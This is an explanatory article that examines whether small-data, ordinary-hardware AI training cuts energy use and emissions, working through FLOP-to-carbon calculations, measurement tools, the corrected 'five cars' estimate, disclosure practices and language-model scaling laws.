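# Does training AI models on small datasets and ordinary hardware reduce energy use and carbon emissions?

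## What is claimed, and how a training run's emissions are calculated

Small-data AI means building machine-learning models from small datasets, often on a laptop or desktop computer instead of the specialised processors in a data centre. "Frugal" and "low-resource" AI are overlapping names for much the same practice. Its supporters include artists, researchers and human-rights advocates, and many of them believe it is better for the climate than the methods behind large commercial systems. Whether they are right depends on a few physical quantities, how much of the work around a training run one counts, and what the small model replaces.

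A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Training means adjusting the parameters using example data, and an epoch is one full pass through that data. Inference means running the trained model to produce an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. An artist who has "trained a model" on a few hundred drawings may therefore have fine-tuned one that a company had trained on millions of images.

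The chips differ as well. A CPU is the general-purpose processor in every computer. A GPU performs many calculations in parallel, which suits machine learning, and a TPU is a chip Google designed for machine learning. AI servers in data centres use powerful GPUs or TPUs, known as accelerators. Ordinary hardware means laptops, desktops, phones and general-purpose servers without data-centre accelerators. A gaming desktop also has a GPU, so training outside a data centre can still use one.

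### The claim and its advocates

*Small Data for sustainability*, an OpenGlobalRights essay on AI ethics, gives the plainest version of the argument about data, that smaller training datasets "would reduce both the processing and storage capacities required". It adds that developers can check a small dataset for bias more carefully, and can build models for languages that lack terabytes of digital text. The essay's only emissions figure for a model, 284 tons of CO2, is for a large language model, and it gives no measurement of a small one for comparison.

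In *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact of image-generating machine learning*, Marks, MacCormack and Li (2026) propose a tiny image generator, conceived as a conceptual artwork, that would use pictures contributed with permission and train on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They write that such a model "uses much less energy in both training and inference". This is a design goal, as they had not built the generator, warned that they might be unable to, and gave no figure for its power draw or running time. Their plan also starts from an existing version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with about 1.2 billion parameters. They accept that the emissions from training that version's parent model should be counted, which brings their estimate of the footprint to roughly 15,000 kg.

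Artists who want to stay off corporate platforms make the hardware argument most strongly. In *Why Open Small AI Models Matter for Interactive Art*, Canet Sola and Guljajeva (2025) call a model small if it can run on a single machine, ideally one the artist owns, and say that such models use a fraction of the energy of large ones in the cloud. Most of their case concerns running models live in exhibitions and installations, and the study they cite for the energy saving measured inference. They also concede that small models often need high-performance GPUs to run well, so a small model may not run well on ordinary hardware.

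In *Leveraging small datasets for ethical and responsible AI music making*, Bryan-Kinns, Wszeborowska and colleagues (2025) combine the two arguments by defining low-resource models as those that work with limited computing (CPUs or embedded devices instead of cloud GPUs) and modest amounts of training data, sometimes only a few thousand data points. They present this limited use of computing and data as "a form of environmental responsibility". Their paper is based on a workshop for 148 participants, many from music and technology, which gathered views and case studies but did not measure any computer's energy use. The same project's policy report, *Bringing people into AI* (Bryan-Kinns, Sutskova and colleagues, 2025), calls the approach more environmentally friendly because it needs fewer resources, but also gives no measurement.

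Earlier writing on small data in the arts hardly mentions this environmental claim. In *A Small-Data Mindset for Generative AI Creative Work* (2022), Vigliensoni, Perry and Fiebrink, who all later co-authored the 2025 music paper, argued for small datasets mainly because they give artists creative control. If the dataset is how an artist tells the machine what to make, then a dataset small enough to assemble by hand gives the artist more say. Adding or removing a few examples visibly changes the result, and short training times let the artist try again. They also observed that simpler models need less computing power, but they valued this for cost and speed. They mentioned environmental impact once, alongside bias, as a problem that grows with very large models. Their creative argument doesn't depend on whether small-data training reduces carbon emissions, and it doesn't support the claim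 that such training does.

"Less data" and "no GPU or cloud" are also separate claims, and either can be true without the other. A photographer can train on 500 images using a rented data-centre GPU, while a researcher can spend weeks training on a large dataset with a desktop. "Less data" is also ambiguous, because training on 1,000 images for 1,000 epochs involves a million image presentations, as many as training on a million images once.

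### From arithmetic to emissions

Training consists of a very large number of additions and multiplications. The unit for counting them is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is its FLOP/s, operations per second. No chip runs at its advertised peak throughout a job, because it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other parts of the program. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. The running time follows:

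time = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Suppose a laptop has a peak of one trillion FLOP/s and a training job achieves 30% of it. If the job requires 1.08 × 10¹⁶ operations, it takes 36,000 seconds, or ten hours.

The next step is to calculate the energy used. Watts measure power, the rate at which a device draws electricity, and kilowatt-hours (kWh) measure energy, the total it has drawn. A device drawing 1,000 watts uses one kWh in an hour. In a data centre, cooling and power equipment use additional energy. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026) defines it as a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, give a typical range of 1.2 to 1.7. For a laptop at home the value is close to 1, unless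 someone runs air conditioning to cool it.

energy = time × power × PUE

The power in this formula has to cover the whole machine. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a paper on the energy use of language models, multiplies the measured draw of each GPU by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and related equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. Together the two factors slightly more than double the figure, so an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that Canet Sola and Guljajeva list at 700 watts, accounts for about 1,460 watts at full power. Comparing a laptop's draw at the wall with a GPU's rating alone therefore understates the power needed to run the GPU.

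A more common mistake is the opposite one, assuming that the chip with the higher wattage uses more energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a faster chip needs less time. Canet Sola and Guljajeva report that power per chip rose from 400 watts for Nvidia's A100 to 700 for the H100, but they note that the later H200 does more work at the same 700 watts, so each computation uses less energy. Two machines are best compared by the energy each uses per operation, including overheads.

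Wang and colleagues built their own version of the formula to estimate emissions for thousands of models whose developers had published few details. They multiply by the number of GPUs to get total power and divide by the same number to get the running time, so the number cancels. Their formula therefore gives the same energy use for eight GPUs working for one hour as for one GPU working for eight. Utilisation cancels too, because they assume that a chip's power falls in proportion to the work it does. This assumption helps when nobody recorded the actual power, but it can underestimate the energy used by idle hardware. If a chip still draws much of its full power while waiting for data, poor utilisation increases energy use, and the formula given above, with power measured on the machine, will include that increase.

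The last step converts energy use into greenhouse gas emissions by multiplying it by the electricity's carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e emitted per kWh supplied. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The total also includes a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of it. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* sets out the usual method for calculating this share, which is to divide a machine's embodied emissions by its expected lifetime and multiply by the time the project used it.

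emissions = energy × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

In the formula, a smaller dataset can lower only the FLOP count and the quantities that depend on it. Changing the machine affects peak speed, utilisation, power, PUE and the embodied share, but not the FLOP count. Carbon intensity depends on where and when the machine is plugged in, so a smaller dataset does not affect it, and using a laptop changes it only if the laptop is on a different grid from the data centre.

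### The laptop run in figures

If the laptop draws 50 watts during the ten-hour job, it uses 500 watt-hours, or 0.5 kWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the world-average carbon intensity of electricity at 445 g per kWh in 2024, which gives about 0.22 kg of CO2. Its newer figure, 435 g for 2025 in *Electricity 2026* (2026), gives the same rounded result. Both figures count only CO2, so a full CO2e total would be somewhat higher. The job's share of the laptop's embodied emissions is additional.

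The laptop's ten-hour training run emits little CO2e, about as much as driving a little over half a mile in an average US petrol passenger vehicle. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in its *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* that such a vehicle emits 393 g of CO2e per mile. The run also uses half the electricity of a washing-machine cycle. Challenge Data's *Frugal AI Guide*, an introduction for data scientists, equates one cycle with 1 kWh, or three to five hours of television.

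The same run can emit more than ten times as much in one country as in another. It emits about 0.02 kg in France, using Challenge Data's figure of 44 g per kWh, and 0.35 kg in India, using the IEA's figure of 695 g per kWh.

*Position* (2026), a position paper on the footprint of open models and their derivatives, lists representative values for GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model of 2023: 0.4 kW per processor, 2,400 hours, a PUE of 1.2 and 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh. Multiplying these gives about 460 kg of CO2 for a single processor, which must then be multiplied by the number of processors in the cluster.

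The contrast between 0.22 kg and such numbers makes the small-data claim intuitively appealing. But it compares very different products, and few people who train a model on a laptop would otherwise have trained GPT-4.

### What "meaningfully" can mean

A saving can be large on one scale and invisible on another, and discussions of small AI often slide between three of them.

One way to compare training runs is by the energy they use to do the same work. For hardware, this means running the same training job on two machines. An H100 with its overheads draws about 29 times as much power as the 50-watt laptop, so it uses less energy for the job only if it finishes more than 29 times as fast. For data, the same work means producing an equally good model. Halving a dataset brings no useful saving if the resulting model can't serve its purpose, so researchers look for coresets, which are subsets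 chosen so that a model trained on them does about as well as one trained on the whole dataset.

Emissions can also be calculated for a whole project. An artist's or researcher's total then includes failed attempts, training runs that never reached an exhibition, use of the model afterwards, and perhaps a new computer bought for the purpose. The choice of what to count can affect the total more than any feature of the training run itself. Marks and colleagues attribute 15,000 kg of emissions to their tiny generator, about as much as 67,000 of the ten-hour laptop runs, and nearly all of it is included because they count the parent model.

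The widest scale is AI as a whole. Wang and colleagues estimate that training 5,227 popular open models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, give or take 24,000. They consider this a conservative lower bound for publicly released open models, and it excludes closed commercial systems. If a million people each avoided one laptop-sized run, they would save about 220 tonnes, less than 0.5% of that estimate. Individual savings can therefore be too small, even when added together, to noticeably change a total that large organisations dominate.

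At any scale, the saving depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have run the same job on a rented GPU changes only the machine, so any saving is a fraction of the job's already small emissions. Someone who would have trained a much larger model saves much more. In the arts, the most common alternative is probably a commercial service whose model has already been trained, so training at home avoids only the emissions from using that model (inference). Challenge Data cites 1.14 g of CO2e for a page of text from Mistral Large 2, a commercial language model, including the manufacture of the servers. The laptop run, at 0.22 kg, emits as much as about 195 such pages. A poet who trains a small model at home to avoid requesting fifty pages therefore raises emissions slightly, and someone who would otherwise have used no AI adds the full 0.22 kg.

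The counterfactual affects the choice of carbon intensity too. When demand falls a little, grid operators turn down the power stations that run only when needed, which tend to burn fossil fuel. For this reason, the EPA uses 394 g of CO2 per kWh for electricity used in the United States and 672 g for electricity avoided. Half a kWh therefore counts as 0.20 kg in a footprint and 0.34 kg as a saving. The higher figure is more suitable for assessing a claim that small-scale training reduces emissions, because that claim is about avoided electricity.

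For AI as a whole, the counterfactual includes how companies and other users behave. Small-scale training could lower total emissions if enough people turned away from large models to make developers train fewer of them or run them less. Marks and colleagues, though sympathetic to tiny models, expect efficiency to work against this in the present market, because models that fit on cheaper devices will lead more people to buy such devices and run AI on them. This is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency prompts extra use that cancels part or all of the saving.

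## How researchers have estimated the carbon cost of training

The laptop example assumed a power draw of 50 watts. For real training runs, researchers measure electricity use with a meter at the wall, run software that reads sensors inside the chips, or calculate the energy from what a developer has published about the hardware and the computation. These methods can give results that differ by a factor of two or more for the same run. Figures for small models tend to come from software and figures for large commercial models from calculation, so comparisons between them also reflect the two methods' different errors.

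### Meters, chip sensors and rated power

A power meter between the computer and the wall socket measures all the electricity the machine draws, including what its fans use and what its power supply loses as heat. Basic meters can cost less than €10. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, automated the readings by pointing a camera at the meter's display.

A power meter measures the whole machine's electricity use, so the machine should be doing nothing else during the test. The reading includes the power the machine would draw while idle, which can be most of the total. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) found that an eight-GPU server used 73% as much energy when idle as when training an image model for the same length of time. Whether to count the idle energy as part of the training run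 depends on whether the machine would have been on anyway. Household meters are no use in a data centre, where the operator needs power distribution equipment that meters each outlet.

Software avoids these practical problems. Intel processors estimate their own energy use, and Nvidia GPUs report their power draw. Two free tools, CarbonTracker and CodeCarbon, query these sensors every 10 or 15 seconds while a program runs, add up the energy and multiply it by the carbon intensity of the local electricity to estimate emissions. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's footprint, rates this approach as highly precise because it uses real power readings. But the sensors cover only the chips, so the tools miss the energy lost in the power supply and the energy used by cooling fans and peripherals.

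The sensors also have faults. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) reports that Nvidia's sensor is accurate to within 5%, but *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which tested more than 70 GPUs, found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor samples only 25% of the running time. The readings can therefore miss large changes in power during the other 75%. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that Nvidia's GPUs update their readings only about ten times a second, so some researchers artificially lengthen short programs to collect enough samples. These faults should matter less for a long, steady training run than for a brief or uneven one.

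When a tool can't read a sensor, it may use an assumed value instead. CodeCarbon assumes that the processor draws 50% of its thermal design power, a manufacturer's rating of the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove, which researchers use as a stand-in for maximum power. Reading Intel's sensor usually requires administrator rights, and the versions of CodeCarbon that Bouza Heguerte and colleagues tested could measure only Nvidia GPUs. On ordinary hardware, therefore, part of a reported measurement may be a guess. The tools can also overestimate energy use. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) notes that CodeCarbon cannot measure individual processor cores, so on a shared server it includes the energy used by other people's work.

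Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compared seven tools, using meters on three machines. In their longer test, they trained an image denoiser, a model that removes visual noise from pictures, on 50,000 images for 80 epochs. Training took one to two hours, depending on the machine. The table gives the energy in kWh according to the meter, the two sensor-based tools, and the ML Emissions Calculator, a web form that multiplies running time by the GPU's rated power.

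| Machine | Meter | CodeCarbon | CarbonTracker | ML Emissions Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, one GPU | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory server, three GPUs | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Cluster server, eight GPUs | 2.10 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 4.80 |

CodeCarbon's estimates were 80 to 95% of the metered energy, and CarbonTracker's were 64 to 90%. These figures come from individual runs, not averages. In the other test, which trained a digit recogniser in about a minute, CodeCarbon's estimates reached 102%, but on two of the machines the meter took only one reading during the job.

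Fischer repeated the comparison in 2025 with a newer version of CodeCarbon, on a workstation with a high-end gaming GPU, and found that the tool underreported energy use by 20 to 30%. The test ran 50 image and language models that were already trained, so it checks the tool's power readings but not a complete training job. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, puts the usual shortfall at about 20%. If CodeCarbon reports 0.40 kWh for a run on similar equipment, the machine probably drew between 0.50 and 0.57 kWh from the wall.

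When Fischer ran the image models on the CPU alone, as someone with a cheap laptop would, the errors for nearly all of them were more than ten times as large as on the GPU. Part of the increase may reflect a larger total, because Fischer compared absolute amounts of energy, not percentages, and a CPU usually needs more energy for the same images. Even so, a meter is the safer choice for anyone who wants to show that training on a CPU saves energy.

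Calculating energy use from rated power requires no access to the machine, and it is reasonably accurate when one GPU is busy throughout. On the desktop, the calculator overestimated energy use by 12%. On the eight-GPU server, its estimate was more than twice the metered energy because it assumed that all eight GPUs were at full load, when their average load was 14%. The method can also underestimate energy use. Fischer's calculation assumed a constant 300 watts for the GPU, while the whole workstation drew up to 534 watts, and the errors ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high.

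If the running time is missing too, researchers have to derive it from the FLOP count and an assumed utilisation. Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against 292 models whose developers had published a figure for training emissions. After they removed outliers, 74% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the published figure and 82% within a factor of three. Agreement with metered electricity use would be stronger evidence, but only 15 of the 5,227 models in their study came with a figure for electricity use.

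### Where "five cars" came from

The best-known figure in this field, that training one AI model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes, comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a study of models that process human language. The researchers ran each model on their own GPUs for up to a day, sampled the power draw through the chips' sensors, and multiplied it by the training time the model's developers had reported. One model was a large version of the Transformer, the design on which most language models now build. Its training took 84 hours on eight GPUs, which drew 1,515 watts together with their server. Including data-center overhead (a PUE of 1.58), this used 201 kWh, which at the average US carbon intensity produced 192 lb (87 kg) of CO2e.

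A second entry for the Transformer, "w/ neural architecture search", showed emissions of 626,155 lb (284 tonnes). Neural architecture search is an automated procedure that trains and compares many candidate designs to find a better one. A Google team had used it to develop an improved version, the Evolved Transformer, and had reported 979 million training steps for the whole search. Strubell and colleagues put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 lb, so the search emitted about as much as five cars. The OpenGlobalRights essay on small data also gives 284 tonnes for a large language model, and that figure very probably comes, directly or indirectly, from this estimate.

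In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues recalculated the search's emissions as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Most of them worked at Google, and one, David So, had led the search, so they knew which chips and data centre it had used. Google had an interest in a lower number, but most of the correction can be reconstructed from the figures that Strubell and colleagues published.

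Strubell and colleagues had calculated that the search would take about 32,600 hours on a single TPU. This was correct or nearly so. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper, restates the corrected emissions figure as 3.2 tonnes for 1,360 days of TPU use, which is 32,640 hours. But Strubell and colleagues had no public figure for a TPU's power draw, so they converted the search to GPU time. They used the large Transformer's rate of 84 hours on eight GPUs for every 300,000 steps, although their TPU figure assumed a smaller base model that needed ten hours on one TPU for the same number of steps. The conversion therefore turned every 10 TPU-hours into 672 GPU-hours.

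Comparing the two papers' numbers shows roughly how much each cause contributed to the error. Patterson and colleagues calculated, from power measurements, that training the large Transformer on Google's TPUs in an efficient data centre takes 40 kWh. The 2019 paper's figure was 201 kWh, so differences in hardware and data centre account for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of about eighteen arose because the 2019 paper treated every step of the search as a step in training the large model. Both calculations used a carbon intensity of about 0.43 kg per kWh, so it contributed almost nothing to the error.

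The figure for ordinary training, which attracted much less attention, was probably too low. For the same job on GPUs in an average US data centre, Patterson and colleagues calculated 316 kWh of energy use and 136 kg of emissions, about 50% more than the original 87 kg. They measured 296 watts per GPU for the whole system, including memory and fans, while Strubell and colleagues' sensor readings work out at 189 watts. Chip sensors would be expected to give a lower figure than a whole-system measurement, but the 2019 team also used a different type of GPU.

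The "five cars" figure is an estimate of emissions from a search for a model design, which takes a great many training runs, not from typical training. By the 2019 figures, training the large Transformer about 650 times would match one car's lifetime emissions. The corrected estimate for the whole search is about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions. A design found this way can then serve many models. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the Evolved Transformer, which this search produced, saved 48 tonnes of emissions in training one later chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted.

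The comparison understates the emissions from training the largest recent models. Meta reported 8,930 tonnes for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, more than the lifetime emissions of 150 of the same cars.

### How training has grown since 2012

Researchers outside the companies can't measure the energy used in the largest training runs directly, so they have to calculate the long-term trend. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025, revised 2026) estimates the energy use, emissions and metal consumption of 234 models, using a database of 897 notable machine-learning systems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

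Morand and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). For 131 models, the developers had published both the training time and the number of chips, so the researchers multiplied the two. For the other 103, they estimated GPU-hours by dividing the FLOP count by 27% of the chip's peak speed. They got the 27% by comparing the two methods on 100 models where they could use both. Using 20% instead raised estimated average emissions by 10%, and using 35% lowered them by 17%, so the results don't depend heavily on this choice.

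To convert GPU-hours to emissions, the researchers assumed that the chips ran at full rated power, added the power used by the rest of the server, and applied a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to models released since 2018. They then used the carbon intensity of electricity in the developer's home country. They also included a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, assuming that a server lasts three years and is in use half the time.

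The position paper illustrates the method with GPT-4. Epoch AI's data imply 57 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 24,000 GPUs if each ran for 2,400 hours, the value listed in the paper. At roughly 480 watts per GPU, including its share of the server, the machines used 27.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kWh). Data-centre overheads bring the total to 32.8 GWh, about as much electricity as 66 million ten-hour laptop runs. Emissions total about 15,000 tonnes of CO2e, with some 12,200 from electricity and 3,300 from making the hardware.

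OpenAI has not published the inputs, so the accuracy of the result depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the GPU-hours. Morand and colleagues note that the result is close to an earlier outside estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes. That estimate left out hardware manufacturing, so it should be compared with their figure without manufacturing, 12,200 tonnes, which is near the bottom of the range.

Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, made up a median of 23% of total emissions across the models in the study. The share was between 19 and 25% for half of the models and ranged from 12 to 58% overall. Most of the variation comes from the electricity supply, because manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions where power is cleaner. Nearly all of the metal consumption comes from manufacturing, regardless of the electricity supply.

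The energy used to train a model rose exponentially up to 2025, with a fitted growth rate of about 37% a year, enough to double it in a little over two years. Over the same period, chips performed many more operations per watt, yet the models trained on the most efficient chips tended to use the most energy. Morand and colleagues also simulated a 25% annual fall in the carbon intensity of electricity from 2019, and emissions per model still rose.

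Release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy use, though, and developers were still producing models that took little energy to train. The trend is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a small project uses today. It is mainly evidence that small training runs account for a shrinking share of total energy use, because large runs have grown so much.

These results have four main weaknesses:

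- Morand and colleagues used rated power, not measured power. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' eight-GPU test shows how far this can overstate energy when chips are not busy, though a well-run commercial training job should keep them much busier than that.
- Epoch AI's database covers notable models, chosen for their performance or influence, and only 26% of them came with enough information to use. An art student's model would not be in it.
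- Assigning each model to its developer's country can go badly wrong. Morand and colleagues estimate 220 tonnes for BLOOM, an open language model of 2022, against published figures of 50 to 80. They blame their assumptions about where the training took place and its electricity mix; the BigScience project had trained BLOOM in France, where electricity is mostly nuclear.
- The link between efficient chips and high energy use is a correlation. It fits the idea of a rebound effect, in which developers spend efficiency gains on larger models, and the authors favour that reading. But rising investment and competition could have produced the same pattern, and the data can't show how large the models would have been if chips had not improved.

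### Openly shared models and what developers disclose

Wang and colleagues cover more small-scale training, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face. They estimate a total of about 60,000 tonnes for 5,227 models released up to August 2025. Fine-tuned models account for about 4,000 tonnes, or 7%, and models trained from scratch for nearly all of the rest. They do not give a full breakdown by size, but they attribute most of the emissions to a relatively small number of extremely large training runs. Their estimate for Llama 3.1 405B alone, 8,176 tonnes, is about 14% of the total. Estimated emissions rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–2021 to more than 40,000 in 2024–2025.

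Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models emitted about 1.6 times as much per unit of computation as the others, which counts against the idea that working on a small scale is cleaner in itself. Their explanation is that large developers train in efficient data centres, often on cleaner grids, while fine-tuning is spread across many smaller, less efficient facilities. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

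The data on smaller models are also poor. About half of the repositories disclosed no more than a parameter count, and where even that was missing, Wang and colleagues used the average for comparable models. The average fine-tuned model in their study emitted 8 tonnes, as much as 36,000 of the laptop runs. The study covers only models with more than 5,000 downloads, so it is a poor guide to what an artist or a student does at home.

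Direct disclosure would settle many of these questions, but fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million repositories on Hugging Face include any environmental figure, and the makers of the most influential closed models mostly publish nothing about the energy they used. Estimates that cover whole projects are even rarer. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) calculated carbon emissions of 36.5 tonnes for a family of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Training the final models accounted for 65%, international flights for 18%, data storage for 12%, and research and development experiments for 4%.

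The newest disclosures come from Meta and Nvidia. Meta has published training emissions for its 2025 Llama 4 models, as it had for Llama 3.1. In the same year, Nvidia reported 5,380 tonnes for Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the model's page. That is nearly ten times the 552 tonnes estimated for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, although Nvidia reported only about a hundredth of GPT-3's computation. Wang and colleagues rejected the figure as implausible, and it has since disappeared from the page.

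Disclosed emissions can also be far too low. The page for Text-Moderation, a small model that classifies text, gave its training emissions as 0.04 g. Wang and colleagues calculated that a data-centre GPU would emit this much in about one second, which is too short to train or even fine-tune such a model. They discarded 46 of the 338 models that had an emissions figure because of errors like this or mistakes such as wrong units.

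## How dataset size and model size set the amount of computation

A smaller dataset can lower emissions only by lowering the FLOP count. For Transformer language models, a short formula estimates that count from the model's size and the amount of text it processes. Because the count depends on both, training on a small dataset sometimes takes very little energy and sometimes a surprising amount.

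### Six operations per parameter per token

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. They estimate the computation for training as:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number that comes from the text so far and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes two operations per parameter for every token. Training then compares the prediction with the token that came next and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition to work out the change, and another pair to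 carry the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token.

The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, mainly comparing each token with the ones before it. That adds roughly a tenth to the total for a model with 125 million parameters reading about a thousand tokens at a time. The result also depends on which parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study included them. For a model with 108 million parameters, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists counts from 76 million to 128 million under different definitions. Leaving out the embeddings removes more than 90% of the parameters in a model with 5 million,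 so estimates for tiny models can be far off.

The formula counts a token every time the model processes it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which counts as ten thousand words.

Training a model with 125 million parameters on 100 million tokens, or roughly 70 million words, takes 6 × 125 million × 100 million = 7.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one epoch. Ten epochs take 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as a single pass over a billion tokens. If the machine performs 10¹¹ operations per joule, one epoch uses about 0.2 kWh and ten use about 2.1 kWh (a joule is one watt for one second, so a kWh is 3.6 million joules). At the world-average carbon intensity of electricity for 2024, this emits roughly 0.09 kg of CO2 for one epoch and 0.9 kg for ten.

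The assumed rate of 10¹¹ operations per joule suits a modern GPU better than an ordinary processor. The laptop in the first worked example performs 6 × 10⁹ operations per joule, so it would need about 17 times as much energy for the same run.

Models for images or sound need a different constant, but repeated passes count in the same way.

### Less data, with and without a smaller model

If the model and the number of epochs stay the same, computation falls in proportion to the data, so a tenth of the data needs a tenth of the energy. This applies to artists who fine-tune an existing model, because someone else has already chosen its size. If that model is large, training it on even a small dataset can take a lot of computation. When training adjusts all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, one pass over 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than five times the computation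 of the 125-million-parameter model's pass over 100 million tokens.

Someone who trains a model from scratch on less data can also make the model smaller. The usual guide to how much smaller is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the combination of model size and data that gives the best result for a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that the two should grow together, so a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, an earlier model that took the same computation but had four times as many parameters and a quarter of the data. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter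 is now a common rule of thumb, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The ratio follows from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to a model's error in predicting text, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

E is the part of the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. When the computation (6 × N × D) is fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, and the error is lowest where αA ÷ Nᵅ equals βB ÷ Dᵝ. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio of D to N is (B ÷ A)^(1/α) for any computation budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that this ratio is 20 when α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A.

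At 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D ÷ 20, so the computation is 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D, or 0.3 × D². Training on a tenth of the data, with a model a tenth the size, therefore takes a hundredth of the computation. Training a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.8 kWh at the assumed rate. Training a 5-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 0.008 kWh.

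Shrinking the model along with the dataset gives the largest savings, but it also makes the model worse, because the second and third terms of the error both rise. A well-chosen dataset may offset some of this increase. It may also work best with a larger model, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites evidence that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

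Developers also depart from the ratio on purpose. To make a model cheap to run, they may train it on 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). A model with a billion parameters then processes two trillion tokens, which takes a hundred times as much computation as 20 tokens per parameter would. Training a small model can therefore use a great deal of energy.

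### Repeating a small dataset

The 20-token rule assumes that every token is new, but people with small datasets usually train on the same tokens more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how useful repeated tokens are by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs.

One experiment compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters each. The first trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens, and the second for four epochs on 44 billion. The final error was only 0.5% higher with the smaller dataset. This is useful for anyone short of text, but it saves no energy in training because each model processed about 178 billion tokens, which takes about 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

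With more repetition, each pass teaches the model less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for this, in which U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass:

value in new tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

This value never exceeds 16 times the dataset's size, however often a developer repeats the dataset, but the computation grows with every pass. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 125 million parameters and 100 million tokens.

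| Epochs | Computation (FLOP) | Energy at 10¹¹ FLOP per joule | Value in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 kWh | 100 million |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8 kWh | 370 million |
| 10 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 kWh | 780 million |
| 40 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 kWh | 1.5 billion |
| 450 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 94 kWh | 1.6 billion |

The estimates in the last column are optimistic for long runs because the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text. Some models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs began to get worse partway through.

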